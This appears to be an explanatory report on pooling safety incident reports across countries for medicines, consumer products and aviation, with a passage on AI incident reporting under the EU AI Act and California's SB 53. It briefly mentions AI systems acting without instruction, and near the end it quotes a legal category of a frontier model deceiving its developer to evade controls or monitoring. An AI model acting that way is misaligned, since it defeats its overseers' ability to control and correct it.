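# Combining safety incident reports from different countries while keeping them comparable

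## How shared reporting systems work and what comparability means

A safety incident report records that a product or service harmed someone or could have. Doctors write them about medicines, airlines about flights, and market inspectors about toys and cosmetics. Each country decides which events must be reported to its authorities, and many reports never leave the country where they were written. Several fields, however, have federated reporting systems, in which national or regional bodies collect reports under their own rules and pass them to a shared pool. Three long-running examples are VigiBase, the World Health Organization's (WHO) database of suspected side effects of medicines; Safety Gate, the European Union's alert system for dangerous consumer products, formerly called RAPEX; and ADREP, the accident and incident database of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO),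 the United Nations agency for air transport.

A shared pool contains reports that people wrote under different rules. If one country sends three times as many reports as its neighbour, its medicines may be doing more harm, but it may also define an incident more broadly, or its doctors may find the form easier to fill in. Reports are comparable when a difference between two sets of them reflects a difference in events, not in how people defined, counted, classified or reported those events. No international pool is fully comparable, but a pool can still be very useful. How comparable the reports need to be depends on what people want to do with them.

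### Why countries pool reports

Countries combine incident reports mainly because one country may see too few cases of a rare failure to recognise it. Medicines are the clearest example. Companies test a medicine in clinical trials before it goes on sale. The WHO explains in *What is Pharmacovigilance?* that these trials follow a relatively small number of selected people for a short time, and that some side effects emerge only once a much more varied population has used the medicine for longer.

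Suppose a hypothetical medicine causes liver failure in one of every 100,000 people who take it for a year. A one-year trial with 3,000 patients has about a 3% chance of seeing a case. After the medicine goes on sale, a country with 50,000 users can expect one case every two years. In *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, a comparison of four databases, Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026) required at least five reports, among other conditions, before they treated a pairing of medicine and event as a statistical signal. The country would take ten years to collect five reports, while forty such countries together would take three months. These times assume that every case is reported. If only one in ten is, the single country would need 100 years and the forty countries would need two and a half.

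The WHO's Programme for International Drug Monitoring, the network behind VigiBase, has existed since 1968 to pool reports from different countries. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which operates it, writes in *The WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring* that this alerts countries to patterns that "might not be evident from their local data alone". *Haemorrhagic event reporting with concomitant gemcitabine and warfarin*, a study of bleeding in patients who took a cancer drug together with a blood thinner, used VigiBase because the combination is uncommon and any single national system would hold too few informative reports.

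Air accidents are rare in the same way. ICAO counted 85 accidents in 2025 on scheduled commercial flights by aeroplanes heavier than 5,700 kg, four of them fatal. ICAO has 193 member states, so more than half of them cannot have had a single such accident that year. Rarity is less of a reason to share reports on consumer products. The same faulty toy may be on sale in twenty countries at once, and the first authority to test it can save the others from repeating the test.

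### Three routes into a shared pool

Suppose a patient develops a severe rash after starting a new antibiotic. The doctor suspects the medicine and reports the case to the national pharmacovigilance centre, the office that the health ministry or another authority has set up to monitor medicine safety. The national centre files an individual case safety report, the basic record in medicine safety, which covers one patient, one or more suspected medicines and one or more adverse events. It then forwards the report to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre. According to that centre's *Being a member of the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring*, members send their reports at least every quarter in a format compatible with E2B, an electronic standard that puts the patient's age, the medicine and the reaction in the same fields whichever country the report comes from. Reports from the EU first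 go into EudraVigilance, the database of the European Medicines Agency (EMA). EMA's *Transfer of data on suspected adverse reactions to WHO* states that EU law requires the agency to transfer them to Uppsala.

A Safety Gate alert reports a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm, whether or not it has caused any yet. Suppose a market surveillance authority, the national office that checks goods on sale, tests a doll and finds that its eyes come off and could choke a small child. The authority can enter an alert before any child has choked. Its counterparts in the other countries then look for the same doll on their own markets, and if they find it, they act and notify the system of what they did. The European Commission (2026), in *Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products*, lists the usual measures: withdrawing the product, stopping it at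 the border, ordering online marketplaces to remove the listing, or recalling it from buyers.

ICAO's *E2 & Annex 13 Reporting* (2026), a set of training slides, gives a worked example in which a British Boeing 737 flies into a mountain in the French Pyrenees. The airline, the police or air traffic control informs the French accident investigation authority. France, as the state where the accident happened, notifies the United Kingdom, where the airline is based and the aircraft is registered, and the United States, where Boeing designed and built it. If the aircraft is a jet or above a certain weight, France also notifies ICAO, and that notification opens the record in ADREP. After releasing their final report, the investigators send ICAO a data version of it, coded in ICAO's categories. A state can type all this into ICAO's online form or connect its national database to the shared software.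 ADREP takes incidents as well as accidents, including near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not, such as two airliners passing much too close to each other.

The three pools differ greatly in size. ADREP holds about 45,000 records, according to Knowt's *ICAO Safety Report 2025 Edition*, a weak source because it consists of a student's notes on an ICAO publication.

| | VigiBase | Safety Gate | ADREP |
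|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Uppsala Monitoring Centre, for the WHO | European Commission | ICAO |
| Members | More than 170 full and associate members | National authorities of the EU and European Economic Area | ICAO's 193 member states |
| One record | One patient's suspected reaction | One dangerous product | One accident or incident |
| Size | 42.4 million reports at the end of 2025 | 4,671 alerts and 5,794 follow-up actions in 2025 | About 45,000 records |
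| Source for size | Panajotovikj and Mestres | European Commission | Knowt |

These sizes are a very poor measure of how dangerous medicines, toys and aircraft are. ADREP is small largely because states are required to send it only accidents and a limited class of incidents. The European Central Repository, which holds every kind of occurrence reported to aviation authorities in Europe, received more than 350,000 reports in 2024 alone, according to an ICAO regional paper.

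Membership is also a poor guide to who contributes reports. ICAO's *Introduction to ECCAIRS 2* (2026) acknowledges that many states do not yet fully comply with their ADREP reporting obligations. Panajotovikj and Mestres found that, excluding reports on COVID-19 vaccines, 43.7% of VigiBase reports came from the Americas, 4.1% from the WHO's South-East Asia Region, which includes India, and 1.6% from its African Region. Some of the difference arises because people in the poorer regions take fewer medicines. Some is due to underreporting, the share of reportable events for which no report reaches the system.

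### What each use of the pool demands

People use pooled reports for three purposes, each of which requires better data than the one before: to warn others quickly, to detect a pattern nobody has yet described, and to compare how often things go wrong in different places.

A warning is useful if the recipient can tell which product was involved, what happened and how serious it was. It is just as useful if the sending country reports only one in fifty such cases. Safety Gate is mostly used for such warnings, which don't require accurate counts, and it works well. In 2025, the European Commission's web crawler searched more than 1.6 million websites for products already listed in Safety Gate and found over 20,800 of them still on offer.

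To detect a new pattern, analysts must also be able to group similar cases. If one country files a reaction under "fainting" and another files the same reaction under "irregular heartbeat", both categories may have too few reports to attract attention. A shared database therefore needs a taxonomy, which is a fixed set of defined categories for classifying incidents. Analysts of VigiBase can then check whether an event is reported more often with one medicine than with all the others. They usually don't know how many people took the medicine, but they don't need that number for this comparison.

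Comparing rates between places requires two further things, and the first is a consistent count. Both places must agree on what makes one incident, and a similar share of each place's incidents must reach the pool. Duplicates alone can make counts inconsistent. When Panajotovikj and Mestres removed repeated reports, VigiBase shrank from 42.4 million to 39.5 million reports, a loss of about 7%, while FAERS, the main American database for medicines, shrank from 26.3 million to 20.3 million, a loss of 23%. Who writes the reports also differs. Consumers wrote 53% of the reports in FAERS and 7% of those in JADER, its Japanese counterpart, where physicians wrote most of them. Panajotovikj and Mestres advise treating all the differences they found as characteristics of the reporting systems rather than of patients' health.

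Counts in Safety Gate have a similar weakness, since they depend on what inspectors look for. Alerts reached a record high in 2025, more than double the number in 2022. The European Commission sees this as a sign that the system is working better, which is plausible but hard to tell from the alerts alone. Cosmetics made up 36% of the 2025 alerts, and almost eight in ten of those concerned a single banned fragrance, so one chemical accounts for more than a quarter of the year's total. A country whose laboratories test for it will look far worse than one whose laboratories do not, even if the same products are on sale in both.

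The other requirement is a known exposure, meaning the amount of use during which incidents could occur, such as the number of flights or doses. It is the denominator of a rate. Pooled reports on medicines lack this figure. In *Global pharmacovigilance overview of adverse drug reactions associated with propofol*, Alorfi, Aldabbagh and colleagues had the WHO's worldwide reports on propofol, a common anaesthetic, but could not say how often it harms patients or whether it is riskier than the alternatives, because nobody had recorded how many people received it.

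Aviation does have the denominator, since flights are easy to count. With 85 accidents on 38 million flights, ICAO calculated a rate of 2.2 accidents per million departures for 2025. But rates are comparable only if accidents are counted the same way. For the same year, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, recorded 51 accidents on 38.7 million flights, or 1.32 per million, as reported in AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks*. The two flight totals differ by only about 2%, so nearly all of the gap must come from which events each organisation counted as accidents. Comparing one region's ICAO rate with another region's IATA rate would therefore show a large safety gap even if the two regions were equally safe.

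Even when the counting rules match, a small number of accidents limits what a comparison can show. ICAO's European region had 25 accidents in 2025, a rate of 2.70 per million, compared with 2.2 worldwide. With only 25 accidents, chance alone could move the region's rate anywhere from about 1.7 to 4.0, so the higher rate may not mean that the region is less safe.

### A good warning and a bad ranking

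Reports from Switzerland and Austria show how the same data can be useful for one purpose but misleading for another. *Cross-national disparities in drug interaction reporting and assessment between Switzerland and Austria* (Rainer, Martinez De la Torre and colleagues, 2026) examines VigiBase reports from 2008 to early 2024 in which two or more substances had apparently interacted to harm a patient. The two neighbouring countries are closely alike, with some nine million people each, similar age distributions, universal health coverage and largely the same medicines on the market.

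The pool works as a source of warnings. A Swiss report of QT prolongation, a heart rhythm disturbance that can be fatal, in a patient on two particular medicines is useful to a doctor anywhere who prescribes the same pair. The pool is somewhat less useful for detecting patterns. Swiss reports tended to list a mechanism or a measurable effect, such as QT prolongation or raised drug levels, while Austrian reports more often listed symptoms, such as dizziness or agitation. Related cases could therefore end up in different categories, even though both countries' reports were coded in the same vocabulary.

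Report counts are not a reliable way to rank Switzerland and Austria by how common drug interactions are. Switzerland had 1,159 usable reports and Austria 340, which taken at face value makes interactions 3.4 times as common in Switzerland. But Swiss numbers overtook Austrian ones only in 2011 and had reached 199 a year by 2017, and Swiss patients' actual risk is unlikely to have changed that much in so few years. Rainer and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the design of the two systems. In Switzerland, clinical pharmacology units assess the reports, while the Austrian federal office can assess them without such specialists. The study is descriptive, so it cannot prove this explanation. It also lacked figures on how many people in each country took interacting medicines, so part of the gap may be real. The reports alone cannot show how much. If the Swiss system does identify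 more cases, ranking the countries by report counts would make the one with better reporting look less safe.

### Why the question now arises for AI

A developer can release an AI model in most of the world on the same day. Any fault in the model is then present in all of those countries, and the first country to notice it could warn the rest. But each jurisdiction has its own reporting rules. The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", while California's SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", and the two terms cover different sets of events. In late 2026, sharing such reports across borders was still at the proposal stage.

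Because a warning needs so little, a pool of AI incident reports could start to provide useful warnings long before anyone had agreed on categories. Comparing countries would be much harder because it depends on exposure, which here means the number of interactions people have with a model. The company running the model can count these, but a national regulator mostly cannot. For models that anyone can download and run, perhaps no one knows the number.

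## What must be reported in medicines, consumer products and aviation

Incident counts depend on which events must be reported. The conditions that make an event reportable are its reporting threshold, and they differ between medicines, aviation and consumer products. A suspicion that a medicine harmed a patient is enough to make the case reportable. In aviation, an event counts as an accident if it results in deaths, injuries or damage to the aircraft. A consumer product enters Safety Gate when an authority judges it dangerous enough to act against.

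### Suspicion is enough for a medicine

The common rules for medicines come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on technical standards. Its guideline on medicines already on sale dates from 2003. The European Medicines Agency published a revised version as *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), which took effect in the EU in March 2026.

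In this guideline, an adverse event is any untoward medical occurrence in a patient who has received a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it. For example, someone who takes a blood pressure tablet and then breaks a leg skiing has had an adverse event. An adverse reaction is a harmful and unintended response to the medicine, so a causal link must be "at least a reasonable possibility".

This distinction keeps the skiing accident out of the database when the company itself sought the information, for instance through a patient support programme. The company then submits a case only if it or the reporter thinks a causal link is reasonably possible. But when a doctor or patient writes in unprompted, the report counts as a suspected reaction even if it doesn't mention a cause, because writing in is taken to imply suspicion.

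A valid report needs four elements: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, at least one suspected medicine, and at least one adverse event or other observation, such as an overdose. Meeting these requirements does not show that the medicine caused the event. A patient's sex or age group is enough to make them identifiable, and the reporter can stay anonymous as long as it is clear that a real person made the report. A statement such as "twenty patients had a rash" produces no valid reports until the company can link the rash to particular patients. A username on a social network doesn't count as an identifiable patient either.

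The ICH then separates serious cases from the rest. A case is serious if the event:

- resulted in death;
- put the patient at risk of death at the time;
- required admission to hospital or prolonged a stay there;
- resulted in persistent or significant disability;
- was a birth defect;
- was another important medical event that, on medical judgement, might endanger the patient or need treatment to prevent one of the outcomes above.

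The second criterion is narrower than it looks, because it excludes a reaction that might have killed the patient if it had been more severe. The last criterion is broad enough that convulsions a doctor treats at home can qualify, and two doctors could easily disagree about whether a milder case does.

Companies must report a case within 15 calendar days if it is both serious and unexpected. The 15 days start when anyone working for the company has enough information to establish the four elements. A reaction is "unexpected" if the local product label doesn't mention it, or mentions it only in a different form or severity. Liver failure can therefore be unexpected in one country and expected in another, where the regulator has already put it on the label. Each region decides whether the 15-day rule also covers serious reactions that are on the label.

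Some regions require reports of adverse reactions, while others require reports of adverse events. Each region also decides whether companies must report non-serious reactions, medicines that failed to work, and medication errors that harmed nobody, including near misses, such as when a pharmacist catches the wrong tablet before the patient gets it.

### In aviation the outcome decides

The definitions for aviation are in ICAO's *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024), now in its thirteenth edition. An accident is an occurrence linked to the operation of an aircraft, between the time anyone boards intending to fly and the time everyone has got off. It must also have one of these outcomes:

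- someone dies or suffers a serious injury;
- the aircraft suffers damage that affects its strength, performance or handling and would normally need major repair;
- the aircraft is missing or completely inaccessible.

The second outcome excludes damage limited to an engine, or to propellers, wing tips, tyres and similar parts, according to BAAI's *Important Definitions Taken from ICAO Annex 13*, a summary by Malta's accident investigators. Even the destruction of an engine in flight is therefore not an accident in this sense if nothing else is damaged and nobody is hurt.

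ICAO's criteria for a serious injury leave less to judgement than the ICH's. *Definition of aircraft accident and serious incident*, a page on the British government's website, lists a hospital stay of more than 48 hours that begins within seven days of the injury, and any broken bone except simple fractures of fingers, toes or the nose. It also lists injury to an internal organ, second- or third-degree burns of any size, lesser burns over more than 5% of the body, and verified exposure to infectious substances or harmful radiation.

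National versions can still differ slightly. The Singapore Ministry of Transport's *Definition of aviation accident, serious incident and incident* includes cuts that cause "severe haemorrhage". The British page leaves out "severe", so, read literally, it would include smaller cuts.

ICAO counts an injury as fatal if the person dies within 30 days of the accident. A passenger who dies on day 31 is counted as seriously injured, so if nobody else died, the accident is not counted as fatal. According to the note to the definition, reproduced by the online aviation safety library SKYbrary, the limit exists "for statistical uniformity only". Without it, a country that followed patients for a year would report more fatal accidents than one that stopped after a week.

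Annex 13 also covers incidents, which are occurrences other than accidents that affect, or could affect, the safety of a flight. A serious incident is one whose circumstances indicate a high probability of an accident. Whoever classifies an event as a serious incident has to judge how close the aircraft came to an accident, because the outcome does not determine the classification.

ICAO added serious incidents to Annex 13 in 1992, according to *30 years of investigating serious incidents* (2024) by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch. Wilson (2020), in *Air accident investigation*, describes a later amendment, applicable from November 2020, that made investigating them mandatory. The amendment also introduced a risk-based method for deciding which events count as serious incidents, which was sensible because "high probability" of an accident leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

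According to SKYbrary's *ICAO ADREP* (2026), a state has to report an accident to ICAO only if the aircraft's maximum take-off mass is over 2,250 kg. That is about twice the weight of a loaded four-seat Cessna 172, so states can leave many light-aircraft accidents out of ADREP.

For incidents the limit is 5,700 kg, and it applies only if the state has chosen to investigate. Sources differ on whether reporting these incidents is mandatory. SKYbrary's *Reportable Incidents* presents it as a recommendation for investigations that find something of interest to other states, whereas CARC, Jordan's aviation regulator, describes a duty to report every such incident that Jordan investigates. Two states with identical incidents could therefore send ICAO quite different numbers of reports. Regional rules can set a much lower threshold for reporting, as the EU's Regulation 376/2014 does for occurrences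 in European aviation.

### What a Safety Gate entry records

A Safety Gate entry records a measure that an authority or a company has taken against a product, not an injury. The number of entries is therefore a better indication of how often authorities and companies act than of how often products injure people.

The legal basis is the European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which defines a serious risk as one that requires rapid intervention by the authorities. A country that takes a measure against a product with a serious risk must notify Safety Gate within four working days. If the risk is "high", the next level down, or lower, the country must still inform the European Commission but can choose whether to use Safety Gate.

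To place a product on one side or the other, authorities follow a method in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024):

1. Describe a harm scenario, the shortest chain of steps from the defect to the injury. Earlier guidelines called this an injury scenario.
2. Rate the severity of the injury from 1 to 4. Level 1 needs only first aid. Level 2 may need a hospital visit and affects the person for up to six months. Level 3 normally means a hospital stay and either more than six months of impairment or a permanent loss of function. Level 4 covers injuries that could kill or that leave more than about 10% disability.
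3. Estimate the probability of each step and multiply the estimates together.
4. Look up severity and probability in the grid below. If there are several scenarios, the one with the highest risk level counts.

| Probability over the product's lifetime | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | High | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Over 1 in 10 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
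| Over 1 in 100 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Over 1 in 1,000 | Low | High | Serious | Serious |
| Over 1 in 10,000 | Low | Medium | High | Serious |
| Over 1 in 100,000 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Over 1 in 1,000,000 | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Under 1 in 1,000,000 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The probability refers to a single item, so the risk level does not depend on how many are sold and is the same for ten faulty lamps as for ten million. The older guidelines, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/417* (2019), include the number of products on the market only in the later decision about what to do.

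### A socket cover close to the line

The 2019 guidelines contain several worked examples that use the same grid. One concerns the plastic covers that parents fit to electrical sockets to stop small children poking metal objects into them. In the faulty model, the holes are too narrow and the pins of a plug get stuck, so pulling out the plug can also pull off the cover. In the worst scenario, a child is electrocuted, which is severity level 4. The probability of that scenario is the product of seven estimates.

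| Step | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| The cover comes off with the plug | 9/10 |
| The parent doesn't notice | 1/10 |
| A child is playing with a thin metal object | 1/10 |
| Nobody is watching the child | 1/2 |
| The child pushes the object into the socket | 3/10 |
| The object touches a live part | 1/2 |
| The shock electrocutes the child | 1/4 |

Multiplied together, these give 27/160,000, or about 1 in 5,900. That is over 1 in 10,000, so the cover presents a serious risk.

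Suppose a second authority accepts all the other figures but estimates that nobody is watching the child a quarter of the time, not half. The overall probability halves to about 1 in 11,900, which moves the product down one row in the grid and changes its risk level to "high". The first authority must send an alert and the second may choose not to, even though both have the same cover and the same test results.

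It would be hard to say which of them is wrong, because the figure is close to a guess. In a comparison scenario where the socket has no cover, the guidelines put the chance that nobody is watching at 1 in 100. Parents are presumably more careful when they know a socket is open, but the gap between 1 in 2 and 1 in 100 shows how much an assessor's assumptions about family life can matter.

Other products stay at the same risk level even when an estimate changes a lot. One is a candle decorated with seeds that can flare up, set fire to the curtains and fill the home with toxic smoke. The guidelines put the probability of a fatal poisoning at 0.675%. They then lower the chance that someone inhales the smoke from 5% to 0.1%, and the risk is still serious. They call this test a sensitivity analysis and recommend it whenever an estimate is uncertain. If the risk level changes easily, they suggest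 that the assessor consider choosing the higher level to be safe. This advice isn't binding, but if both authorities had followed it, they would have agreed about the socket cover.

The 2024 rules give individual assessors less discretion. They allow at most five steps in a scenario, so the socket calculation would need fewer, broader steps. They also list cases in which authorities can presume a serious risk without an individual assessment. These include small parts in toys for children under three, electrical products with defective components that can cause a shock or fire, products containing a banned chemical, and products that the company has voluntarily recalled.

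These presumptions make authorities more consistent, but they also mean that authorities don't always reach the label "serious" in the same way. The banned fragrance that accounted for more than a quarter of the 2025 alerts falls under the rule on chemicals, so no authority had to estimate how likely those cosmetics were to hurt someone. For a product such as the socket cover, the same label may depend on a series of estimates.

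### Companies now have to report accidents

The General Product Safety Regulation has applied since 13 December 2024. It applies directly throughout the EU, unlike the 2001 directive it replaced, which each country had to turn into national law. It also gave online marketplaces specific duties and, for the first time, required businesses across the EU to report accidents as such.

A manufacturer that learns of an accident must notify the authorities of the country where it happened "without undue delay", through a website called the Safety Business Gateway. The duty covers deaths and "serious adverse effects" on health and safety, permanent or temporary. Importers and distributors must tell the manufacturer about any accident they hear of. The European Commission's *Guidelines for the practical implementation of the Safety Business Gateway* (2025) add that this applies to all consumer products,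 including those with their own EU safety legislation.

This threshold is much vaguer than aviation's. The regulation has no equivalent of the 48-hour rule to define "serious". It is also unclear how much the product must have contributed to the accident. One paragraph refers to an accident "caused by a product" and the next to occurrences "associated with the use of a product". Someone who falls off a ladder with no defects has had an accident associated with its use, but the manufacturer could reasonably deny that the ladder caused it.

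National authorities cannot see all the accident reports either, only the notifications sent to their own country. If a heater burns someone in Portugal, the Polish authorities will normally learn of it through Safety Gate only once somebody has taken a measure against the heater. The new duty should help national authorities find dangerous products, but it does not yet give them a common set of accident data to compare.

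### Four ways to limit divergence

Medicine regulators rely mainly on a harmonised text from the ICH. Its definitions are the same in Europe, Japan and the United States, but their legal force differs. The American draft, the FDA's *E2D(R1) Post-Approval Safety Data* (2024), is headed "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations". The text also repeatedly leaves matters to regional and local requirements, often including what companies must send.

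During the consultation, EFPIA, the European federation of drug companies, objected that a company cannot feasibly treat one case as "spontaneous" in some regions and "solicited" in others, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Overview of comments on ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data*. This difference also makes reports harder to compare, because a solicited case is reported only if someone judges a causal link reasonably possible, while a spontaneous case doesn't need that judgment.

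For consumer products, the EU combines worked guidance for assessors with a central check of their notifications. Two assessors who follow the guidance may still disagree, but because they write down every step, they can see where they disagree, for example about how often someone is watching a child. The European Commission then checks each notification, mainly for completeness, and normally passes it on to the other countries within four working days. It can ask for corrections and change the type of notification, but it accepts no liability for the accuracy of what countries send.

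The 2023 regulation puts some pressure on national authorities to agree. When one country's authority finds a product dangerous, authorities in other countries must presume that it is. If two countries reach different conclusions about the risk, either can ask the Commission for an opinion. They must take "due account" of the opinion but need not follow it. A country that acts on another's alert but rates the risk differently must also explain its assessment in Safety Gate, where other authorities can see it.

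According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, an ICAO standard binds every member state except those that have notified a difference under Article 38 of the Convention, while recommended practices are only advisory. When comparing accident counts, declared differences may be more useful than a common text with unannounced local variations, because readers can see which figures need adjusting. This works only if states declare their differences.

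### A battery fire on board

Suppose a passenger's power bank catches fire on an airliner over France. The crew put out the fire, but the passenger has a second-degree burn on one hand, covering about 1% of her body. A doctor dresses the burn after landing and she goes home.

This is an accident on a plain reading of Annex 13, because any second-degree burn is a serious injury. An airliner weighs far more than 2,250 kg, so ICAO should receive a report. If the burn were only first-degree and the aircraft undamaged, the event would be an incident, or a serious incident if the investigators thought the fire could well have got out of control. If the power bank had caught fire in the terminal, aviation's rules would not apply.

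Under the product rules, the power bank's manufacturer could argue that the burn was not serious. The severity table in the 2019 guidelines puts second-degree burns on less than 6% of the body at level 1, the lowest, although the duty to report accidents does not refer to that table. An online marketplace that sold the power bank would have a weaker argument for not reporting the burn, because once informed of the accident it must report any "actual damage" to a consumer's health.

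If a power bank burns someone on a flight, the severity of the burn has almost no effect on whether the product is entered in Safety Gate. If the authorities find a defective component that can cause a fire, they can presume a serious risk, and they must enter any measure they take in the system. But if the battery was sound and a moving seat crushed it, there may be no defect, in which case the authorities may take no measure and make no entry. ICAO would have a record of the incident in both cases.

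Even a severe burn is not reported to VigiBase, because there is no suspected medicine. If the doctor prescribes a painkiller and it gives her a rash, that is a new case with all four elements, and it could reach VigiBase without mentioning the fire.

The three fields also grade injuries differently. The table below shows how each field's scale would classify this burn and two variations of it. For the ICH criteria, it assumes that a medicine caused the harm.

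| What happens to the passenger | ICH criteria | Annex 13 | EU product severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small second-degree burn, no hospital stay | Normally not serious | Serious injury, so an accident | Level 1 |
| No significant burn, one night in hospital, quick recovery | Serious | Not a serious injury | Level 2 at most |
| Severe burns, death on day 40 | Serious, with a fatal outcome | An accident, but not a fatal one | Level 4 |

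The small burn ranks above the night in hospital under aviation's criteria for "serious" but below it under those for medicines, so a database that copied the word from each field would not rank injuries consistently.

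## What must be reported when an AI system fails

The EU and three American states have passed laws that require AI companies to report certain failures. Most of these laws, like the definition of an aircraft accident, apply only after harm has happened. But in the AI failures that attracted the most attention in 2026, systems did things that nobody had told them to do, usually without injuring anyone. Lawyers disagree about whether the companies had to report these failures.

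### The OECD's definitions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has published definitions that it intends as a global benchmark. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote its 2024 definition of an AI incident. It covers any event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

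- injury or other harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure, such as the power grid;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The OECD also defines an AI hazard, roughly an event or condition that could plausibly lead to one of these harms. This is broader than a hazard in product safety because it also includes near misses. Neither definition requires anyone to report anything. The OECD uses its definition of an incident in its AI Incidents Monitor, which collects cases from the news media, and in a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing an incident.

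### The EU has two reporting duties

The EU's AI Act uses the narrower term "serious incident". Under Article 3(49), this is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

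The OECD's definition would include a two-hour power cut caused by an AI system, even if nobody came to serious harm. The EU's probably would not, because the power came back. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of the terms in the EU's definition vague or undefined. The Act has no equivalent of aviation's rule that more than 48 hours in hospital makes an injury serious. Two companies could therefore reasonably disagree about whether a week of panic attacks after using a chatbot is serious harm to health.

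Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. It must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries. A provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

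Article 73 creates a small federated reporting system within the EU, because national authorities must immediately report every serious incident to the European Commission. However, the combined data will leave out some failures of AI in medical devices. Under Article 73, providers of these devices report only breaches of fundamental rights, because the EU's medical device rules already cover harm to patients, so an AI scanner that misses a tumour would not appear in the AI figures.

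The other duty, in Article 55, covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are the most powerful ones, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their providers must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises such models) and, where appropriate, to national authorities. This duty has applied since August 2025. The AI Office gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026, when its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

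The Act itself sets no deadline in days for these reports. A voluntary Code of Practice does, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the time limits:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model;
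- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act does not list cybersecurity breaches among its harms. The European Commission's guidelines count them as serious incidents, but *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that those guidelines are not binding. A company following the Code could therefore report a breach that, on a strict reading of the Act, it did not have to report.

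### Article 73 probably binds nobody before December 2027

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed many of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. None of its 43 amendments to the Act changes the text of Article 73 or mentions a new starting date for it. The article therefore began to apply on 2 August 2026 along with most of the rest of the Act, the date recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable*.

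However, Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6 determines which systems are high-risk. The Omnibus postponed the classification rules in Article 6 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Until 2 December 2027, no system seems to be legally high-risk, so no provider seems to have to report under Article 73.

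The Omnibus doesn't spell this out, and a regulator could argue that lawmakers who wanted to delay Article 73 would have said so. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that the Omnibus doesn't change the start date of any obligation it doesn't specifically address. But it would be difficult to fine a company for breaking a duty that covers only high-risk systems before the rules for classifying them apply. Another amendment supports the later date. It exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the classification rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems that public authorities use must comply by August 2030 in any case.

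Because of this exemption, the reports in 2028 will come mainly from new and redesigned systems, and the number of systems covered will grow as companies replace the old ones. Reports of serious incidents could therefore rise for years even if AI systems become no more dangerous.

The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. If the same company develops both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it, it will usually report to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The same applies to high-risk systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office then informs the country where the provider, or its legal representative, is based. If an American company with a representative in Ireland has an incident in Portugal, the AI Office would have to tell the Irish authority, but the amendment doesn't require it to tell the Portuguese one.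 Counts by country could reflect where companies have their offices, unless each report also records where the harm happened.

The guidance on Article 73 does not appear to have been finalised by early December 2026 either. The Act required the European Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). When it proposed the Omnibus, it listed the guidance as still under preparation. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning among the aims of the reporting duty and is meant to align with the OECD's work. It doesn't cover reports under Article 55.

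### Three American states share a definition

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. They must report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
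- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

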